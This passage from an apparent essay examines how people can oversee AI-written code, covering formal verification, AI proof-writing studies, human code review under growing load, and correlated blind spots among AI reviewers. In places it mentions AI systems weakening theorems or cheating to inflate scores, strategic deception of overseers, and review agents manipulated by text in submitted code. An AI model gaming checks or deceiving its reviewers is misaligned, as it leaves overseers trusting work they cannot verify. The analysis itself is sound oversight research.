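| Proof tools and frameworks | 10 person-years |
| Whole project | About 25 person-years |

Each verified line of C needed about 27 lines of proof. The team wrote the C code in two weeks and needed 12 person-years to prove it correct, but the code they wrote in two weeks had bugs. NICTA counted 16 bugs found in testing and about 460 found during verification, of which 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Judging whether checking is harder than writing means comparing the 12 person-years with the time needed to write a kernel with none of these faults, and nobody knows how long that would take without a proof. NICTA estimated that a second project of this kind would take about 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for traditional engineering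 without a proof.

Other evidence suggests that proofs prevent faults in the code they cover. The seL4 project quotes researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert, a verified compiler, was the only one they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code, despite using about six years of processor time.

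### AI changes the price of a proof

A proof, like the factors of a large number, is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. An AI system can also fail safely at finding proofs, because the proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step.

Early language models were poor at proving programs correct. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4 proved only 20% of one set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of the set needed just a one-line proof. Their own system combines a small model that suggests one proof step at a time with conventional tools that repair rejected steps and discard dead ends. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Working with the system reduced the proof-writing that experts had to do themselves by an average of 71.1%.

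*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports a more striking result from a simpler method. The researchers used Iris, a library for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They removed the human proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) in its core, left the statements in place, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs without internet access. When the proof checker rejected an attempt, Claude received the error and the unproved goal and could try again, up to 30 times.

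Claude proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours, or just over five minutes each. It proved 79% of them at the first attempt. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

Iris has been public for years, so the model may have learned from the human proofs during training. Kan and colleagues respond that Claude's proofs differ from the originals, except in trivial cases. Their test with 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof language, is better evidence. Claude proved all of them too. However, the original version of Iris already contained proofs of much the same mathematics. People had also written every definition and lemma statement and put them in a workable order, which is a large part of building such a library.

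The study compared Claude with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Both proved all 40 lemmas in an easy sample, but Kimi often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines, whereas Claude could write proofs of more than 200 lines. The proof checker did not need to be more capable to check Claude's proofs than to check Kimi's. It is the clearest case so far of a weak overseer that can check a much stronger system's work, though it checks only whether the proof is valid.

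The method is spreading beyond such experiments. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F\*, a programming language designed for verification, reports that since late 2025 AI agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the specification of the averaging program requires only that the result lie between `a` and `b`. A program that always returns `a` can be proved to meet this requirement, but it is useless. Greater skill at proving would not reveal the problem, because the proof is correct. The roughly 150 specification faults in seL4 show that experts make such mistakes too, although there the work on the proof exposed them.

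Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an account of the company's own work with Claude Opus, describes the same problem. Mistakes in the definitions that the proofs relied on made one theorem weaker than the company had intended. As far as Succinct could tell, Claude did not take shortcuts, and it even proved the stronger version internally. The company still recommends writing such definitions by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

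A less honest system could weaken a theorem on purpose. Kan and colleagues therefore blocked any edit that left a proof unfinished or assumed the conclusion, and rejected work that dropped or changed a lemma. Without such rules, a high score might be as uninformative as GPT-5.6 Sol's best time horizon, which was calculated by counting cheating as success.

A proof also guarantees nothing outside the specification. The averaging program could return the right answer but take an hour if nobody had specified a time limit. The seL4 team still runs performance and functional tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

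### Christiano and Wentworth

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is too confident that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research.

The post gives little argument for this claim. For software, it is most plausible when the checker can run the program and has a clear explanation and good tests from the program's author. These help a great deal if the author is honest, but a dishonest author can write a misleading explanation and tests that avoid the program's faults.

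John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this one belief accounts for most of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he closely researched any of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or carpet, he would usually find it bad in some way that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to improve it. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

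In the comments he gives the example of a contractor who sends him a large piece of C code. He wants to know whether the code does what he wants and has no security holes. He says expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He would also expect a good security expert to be suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

The seL4 project offers some evidence against the first of these points. The project reports that its simplest abstract specification takes about 3,000 lines, compared with roughly 10,000 lines of C. However, a line of specification may take longer to write than a line of code, and a microkernel has an unusually well-defined job. Wentworth could still be right about an ordinary app, whose owner may not know what they want until they see it. Even if AI can write proofs easily, that does not solve the problem he describes, which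 arises before there is anything to prove.

Several commenters said Wentworth had misrepresented Christiano. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy". A buyer may overlook the flaws in a keyboard, but finding them would still be much easier than making a better keyboard from scratch.

Shah's distinction is fair, but the weaker claim, that checking a program is easier than writing it, is not enough for oversight. Suppose a program would take a person ten years to write and one year to check. If an AI system writes it in 11 days, the person still needs a year to check it. And someone who can't follow the program at all can't check it, even if writing it would be harder still.

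Wentworth adds that a single property can make delegation unsafe if people's survival depends on it and they cannot check it. One of his examples is whether a system is strategically deceiving its overseers. A commenter replied that developers can check for many simpler kinds of deception, and can stop or change their training method if it often produces them. That seems a sensible way to gather evidence, but it works only if the simpler kinds are a good guide to the more complex ones.

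### Which skills a checker needs

When an AI system programs better than its overseers, the oversight skill most affected is their ability to read its code. Formal verification reduces the need for that skill, because a proof checker checks the proof that the code meets its specification, and people can concentrate on the specification.

Writing a specification requires some of the same precision as programming, but it also requires knowing what the program is for, which a better programmer doesn't automatically know. A team could read a specification drafted by an AI system. The draft would usually be shorter than the code, but a mistake in it would undermine everything proved from it.

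Knowledge of what could go wrong is harder to replace. A tester who knows that large sums can wrap round will try two very large numbers on the averaging program and find the fault with one test, while a tester who doesn't know this could try thousands of pairs of small numbers and approve the program. An AI system can suggest dangers to look for, and by Leike's argument a person can judge a suggestion more easily than think of it. But the person still needs to know enough to notice when the system omits an important danger.

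## What happens when people review code written by AI?

A reviewer can approve a faulty change because they can't recognise the fault, or because they didn't have time to look for it. These causes need different remedies. Someone who has never heard of sums wrapping round to a negative number won't spot that fault even with extra hours. Training won't help an expert who has forty changes to read in a morning. Most studies of code review record only what reviewers did, so it often takes some work to tell whether they lacked knowledge or time.

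### Skill and time

Suppose a team has 60 reviewer-hours a week. If it has 100 changes to review, each gets 36 minutes. If AI doubles the number of changes and the reviewer-hours stay the same, each gets 18 minutes. The changes may also get longer. If a typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, as happened at one company described below, the reviewer's time per line would fall from about a minute to about 18 seconds.

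A simple model shows how time and skill combine. Let s be the share of faults that a reviewer could find with unlimited time, and let τ describe how slowly they find them. In t minutes, the reviewer finds a share of

s × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

In an invented example, suppose τ is 20 minutes. An expert who could eventually find 80% of the faults finds 67% in 36 minutes and 47% in 18. A weaker reviewer who could eventually find 40% finds 33% and 24% in the same times. The expert finds more in 18 minutes than the weaker reviewer could find in any amount of time. An AI system that programs both better and faster than its reviewers can therefore reduce the share of faults they find in two ways. Its skill lowers s if its faults are harder to recognise, and its speed lowers t.

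### Can programmers recognise a mistake?

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested skill largely in isolation. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true and raises an error if it isn't. Each assertion in this experiment described what a function's result should be, so it was a small specification. When a proof shows that code meets its specification, the specification is the part people still have to check.

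In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged AI-written assertions about ten short functions, one assertion per function. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

In one example from the paper, an assertion checks the output of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion should have skipped only comparisons of a list entry with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. It would therefore raise an error when the function correctly reported that a list containing 3 twice had two numbers close together. The assertion looks reasonable unless the reader thinks of a list with a repeated number.

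Despite the score of 49%, the programmers could partly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, approving 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. But their review was a weak filter. If 10 assertions in every 100 were wrong, reviewers with these rates would approve about 67 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the reviewers would also reject about 23 correct ones.

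Most of the assertions came with an AI-written explanation, and the rest had none. Overall, the explanations did not help. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and they made programmers more confident than they were without an explanation. This is a problem for reviewers who can't follow the code and have to rely on the AI's explanation of it.

The session lasted 45 to 60 minutes, or about five minutes for each short function, so lack of skill probably explains more of the errors than lack of time. In a follow-up, ten developers talked through their reasoning. They often compared each part of the assertion with the matching phrase in the function's description, which can miss a mistake in how the parts work together. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Kaufman and Murali deliberately used many incorrect ones. Newer models probably make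 fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot. The experiment doesn't measure how many faults people would find in a whole program.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To allow for changes that affected the whole company, it also compared them with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

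Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, output per developer was roughly double its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by then, and some of their other methods gave smaller estimates.

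The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
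| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Soon after the company set the target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

These figures mostly suggest that reviewers were short of time. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have done about as much careful review as before, and most of the extra work was approved without comment or got no human review. But growing trust in AI could produce the same pattern, and reviewers may read code carefully and still approve it without comment. We can't tell from the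 records how well anyone understood the code.

Reviewers saved no effort on AI-written code to offset its extra volume. AI-written pull requests attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, but a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

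### What flat reverts prove

If thinner review were letting more faults through, developers might have to undo or repair more changes later. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there.

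This null result could easily have gone the other way. It suggests that obvious failures, which break something within days, did not become much more common per change. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain than other code.

But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The share of changes reverted is

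share with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of those undone

Suppose that 4% of changes have a fault and people notice 60% of the faults. If the share with a fault rises to 6% while people notice only 40%, people notice faults in 2.4% of changes in both cases, and the revert rate doesn't change. The share noticed could plausibly fall when fewer people have read the code. Some faults also take much longer than two weeks to appear, such as a security hole that nobody has attacked yet.

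Even if the fault rate stays constant, the total number of faults grows as developers make more changes. If 2% of changes are faulty, 100 changes contain two faults and 200 contain four. At this company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, though pull requests per developer rose faster. Bug fixes rose faster still, to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

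He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right. Experts could test this more directly by re-reading a random sample of the silently approved changes without knowing who or what wrote them. The company had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools, so another company might get less from AI or handle the review load differently.

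### Who reviews AI's pull requests?

Open-source projects provide much more data than one company, but the data are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. About 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

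In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure for AI-written code therefore seems to come largely from the projects where agents work, some of which have very little review.

People did take part in different ways. In these projects, people were the only reviewers for 8% of the AI-written pull requests that got a review, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, for instance to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% of their comments on human-written code. A reviewer who gives such an instruction may understand the problem or may only be passing on an error message. Duma and colleagues also note that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving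 any trace. Their data do not show whether reviewers lacked skill, time or neither.

The habits of early users may also have been temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. This is good evidence that oversight doesn't always decline as AI writes more code. But whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on how the researchers count the developer who asked the agent to write it. In about 40% of the AI-written pull requests, that developer was the only person to examine the code, and someone checking work they requested is hardly an independent reviewer, even though they know what they asked for.

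### Do reviewers stop looking?

Even when people review AI-written code, they may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

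Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The size of the AI-written changes stayed about the same. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience after allowing for the date and the size of the change.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the code got better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality and accept that they can't rule this out. They argue that if improvements in AI were the cause, the date should have predicted approval better than a reviewer's experience did, but experience was the better predictor. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents better instructions, which would be a good reason to approve more of the resulting code.

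The typical wait from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog. The researchers think the combined evidence best fits habituation under a growing workload. If so, the cause is partly a lack of time and partly drifting attention, which can affect even skilled reviewers who have enough time. Their result is compatible with the one from Agarwal and colleagues, since more changes could get a review while each review became less thorough.

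A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it properly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent links a small change in a program's appearance to the wrong problem report. The change's author accepts the link because it looks authoritative. Other agents then write a misleading summary and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

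AI help can also steer reviewers' attention without improving the result. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-generated reviews. With that help, they found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones, save time, or feel more confident in their conclusions.

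### What engineers say

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its 2026 report on code review. It asked them about both causes in the survey, which Kerner (2026) describes in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*.

Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written.

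Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But a manual review can be shallow. When asked how well they understood the code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about review capacity. The answers are also opinions. Low confidence may have either cause, because even an expert won't thoroughly understand a change they only skim. The engineers surveyed expressed a lot of doubt about AI-written code in general, while the programmers in the assertion experiment were confident about individual judgments that turned out to be wrong.

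A team can use limited review time better by spending more of it on the riskiest changes. With 60 hours for 200 changes, it could give 36 minutes to each of the 50 riskiest and 12 minutes to each of the others. But someone has to recognise the riskiest changes, and 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention.

### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

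People learn to find faults partly by making and fixing mistakes in their own code, so they may get less practice if AI writes it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic in a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most with at least four years of coding experience. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

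According to Anthropic, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%. (The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose an error, much of what a reviewer does. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

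Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used AI. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, and two who had it write code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more regardless of how they used AI.

The trial shows that AI can slow the learning of a new skill over about an hour, but not that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents that do more of the work unasked. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

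Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked more AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among users with no link to the ICPC or the IOI, but not among those on the contests' rosters. The study is observational, so users may have turned to AI because they were improving slowly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out how little evidence there is. The largest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

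Lack of time could also reduce reviewers' skill. A reviewer with too many changes to read may rely on AI's explanations, learn less about the code, and then need longer to understand the next change. Agarwal and colleagues include feedback loops between workload, understanding and skill in a theory they built from 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum discussions by practitioners. They present the theory as a set of hypotheses and expect the result to depend on a team's expertise and how it organises review. To test for such a loop, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for years and measure how many known faults they could still find without AI.

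## Can AI reviewers make up for the limits of human reviewers?

An AI critic could help a reviewer who is short of time or skill. The critic reads the code first and points out possible faults, so the person only has to decide which are real. As Jan Leike argued, that is much easier than finding them. But AI reviewers miss faults too, and often miss the same ones as each other.

### A critic for human judges

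OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. The aim was to help the people whose ratings OpenAI uses to train its chatbots. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
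2. The same contractors rated several AI critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which critiques had found it.
3. OpenAI trained one model to predict these ratings, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also caught more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and also because they had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular library. They add that some people could surely have outperformed the models.

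CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of writing their own, the results covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

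These results are now mainly of historical interest. CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not look through a whole project. Current AI reviewers can search a code base, run it and write their own tests, and they often comment on pull requests without a human checking the comments first.

### How often developers take the advice

Until 2025, AI agents very rarely reviewed code written by other AI agents. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found fewer than 100 pull requests with such reviews in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

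Developers don't adopt most of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Where a comment proposed exact replacement code, the study counted the suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line made it more like the suggestion than the original, and if that change survived into the merged code. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of AI suggestions. The gap was nearly as large for suggestions about defects, at 53.7% and 16.7%.

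However, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people, and each group produced about 14,500 adopted changes. Developers had to read about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two human suggestions, so AI review added useful changes but also took up a lot of attention.

A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, since a developer may fix the problem in another way or find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. The study measures how useful developers found the advice, so it can't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

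### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, directly measured how often AI reviewers miss faulty code. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking every patch, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

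In November 2026, three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the problem report and the code, and could run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
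| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Opus improved little beyond medium effort, while the two smaller models kept improving. Shen and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses only for Opus, so the results for the smaller models are exploratory.

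Even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. About a sixth of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones, so a team that merged them all would be right 83% of the time. Merging only those that Opus accepted at medium effort would raise that to about 91%. That is a real improvement for less than ten cents a review, but the reviewer is still far from reliable at stopping wrong patches.

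The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not require what the stricter test checks. Only six patches clearly broke a requirement in the report, and Opus accepted one of those at medium or high effort. An AI model made these classifications after the experiment, and six patches are too few to estimate a rate. Still, the results suggest that the reviewers did better on clear faults than the table implies.

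Across all settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have decided that the defect didn't matter, or that nobody had asked for the missing behaviour. A human might have decided differently, but only after reading the comments on a patch that the AI had approved.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

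A team could add a second AI reviewer and reject any patch that either one rejects. Suppose each reviewer misses 15% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same faults, however. If each misses a share m, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The correlation ρ is 0 when the two reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 when both miss exactly the same faults. With m = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is 0.0225 + 0.06375, or about 8.6%. That is lower than the 15% one reviewer would miss alone, but nearly four times the 2.25% expected if their misses were unrelated.

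A correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' errors is realistic. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, about 13 patches would have been accepted by both. The actual number was 21, a correlation of about 0.57. Some of the overlap may come from patches that were counted as wrong only because a test was too strict.

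Shared misses can also make code look safer than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in code. To estimate the total, they multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number both found. Opus rejected 29 wrong patches, Haiku rejected 27, and both rejected 22 of the same ones, which gives an estimate of 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36 wrong patches in all. Together they rejected 34, so a manager using this method would conclude that about two had got past both reviewers, when 21 actually had.

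Asking the same model for a second review may help even less. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it reached the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for shared mistakes across many models. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

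k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, k is 0.5. For equally accurate models, k equals the correlation ρ above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

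Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. The preference was weaker after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, but every judge still showed it.

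The models in that study are old, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the numbers don't carry over to code review. Still, if the trend continues, better models will miss fewer faults, but a second opinion from another model will become less useful.

A weaker reviewer with different blind spots can then be more useful than a stronger one with the same blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 15% of faults and a person misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 6% of faults get past both, compared with 8.6% for the two AI reviewers. A person's misses won't be fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone, but people's different blind spots may be the best reason to keep them in code review after AI becomes better at it.

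When AI reviews AI-written code, the reviewer is usually the product that wrote it. Many teams have an agent review the code it wrote. Separately, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 AI-written pull requests on GitHub with at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, and a different product did in 45,269. Some had both kinds of review, and people may have reviewed them too. Even a different product may run on the same underlying model.

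### Faults that depend on outside knowledge

Some faults can't be detected from the code alone. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. The paper reports three small experiments with bugs planted in short Python functions. Each model reviewed each function five times.

In the first experiment, Claude found five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every review. In the second, the five bugs broke conventions of particular industries. Claude always found three of them, found a fourth in four out of five reviews, and never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that is wrong by bond market standards. It criticized something else and called the method correct.

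The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
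| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI reviewers nearly always caught a given bug in all five reviews or in none, so repeating a review added almost nothing. Claude and Codex found the same three bugs, so using both would not have helped, but adding Gemini would have caught a fourth. Amazon Q, which ran on an older Claude model, did worse than Claude, so even related models can differ. In all five reviews of the aircraft bug, which swapped the reserves for jets and propeller planes, Claude stated that the swapped figures were the official rule.

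The experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument. Still, they make it plausible that a second model can help with a fault when one model has learned the relevant rule and the other hasn't, but not when neither has.

An executable specification can fill that gap. It is a set of examples with required results that a computer can run as tests, such as "a list of 10 items shown 5 to a page has items 6 to 10 on its second page". Unlike formal verification, it covers only the examples someone wrote. Zietsman's specifications caught every planted bug, but that was almost guaranteed because the examples targeted those bugs.

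In the first version of the second experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the industry rules, and the reviewer simply compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules to make the test hard. Writing such rules down may therefore help an AI reviewer more than adding another reviewer would. It could also settle cases like the 111 in which a Claude model described a defect but accepted the patch anyway. Someone still has to get the rules right, and the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were poor at noticing wrong ones.

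### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to inspect every change. The strongest part of the argument is the comparison between AI review and human review as it actually happens. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, yet research at Microsoft found that reviews seldom catch deep errors in a program's logic. An AI agent can read the full history of the code and run every test, at any hour, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. As AI writes more code, people increasingly approve changes because they look right and pass the tests. In those cases, requiring human approval slows the work and gives a false sense of safety.

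The evidence on silent approvals supports much of this, because an AI reviewer that stops half of the wrong patches for ten cents is better than a person who approves them unread. Nobody has yet had careful human experts review the same 90 Django patches, so we can't say whether the AI reviewer is better than a person who reads them properly.

Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code for which a named person must be accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. An independent agent would review all other code, and a person would step in only if the agent was uncertain or the change exceeded a set risk threshold. Because agents can approve bad code without warning, Monperrus suggests requiring agreement among several agents, perhaps based on different models, and training them to report when they are uncertain.

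Correlated errors weaken this plan considerably. Agreement between several reviewers is good evidence only if they miss different faults, and people would never see the changes that every agent was confidently wrong about. Claude, for example, was confident about the aircraft fuel rule. Monperrus also accepts that there is no complete defence against submitted code containing text meant to manipulate the reviewing agent. The proposal seems reasonable for routine changes that a team can easily undo, but much less so where one missed fault could do lasting harm.

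A more basic objection is that people would now have to trust the AI reviewer. Someone who can't judge the code can't tell a thorough approval from a careless one either. The overseer is still weaker than the system being overseen, a problem that debate or nested oversight would only partly solve.

### Testing reviewers on known faults

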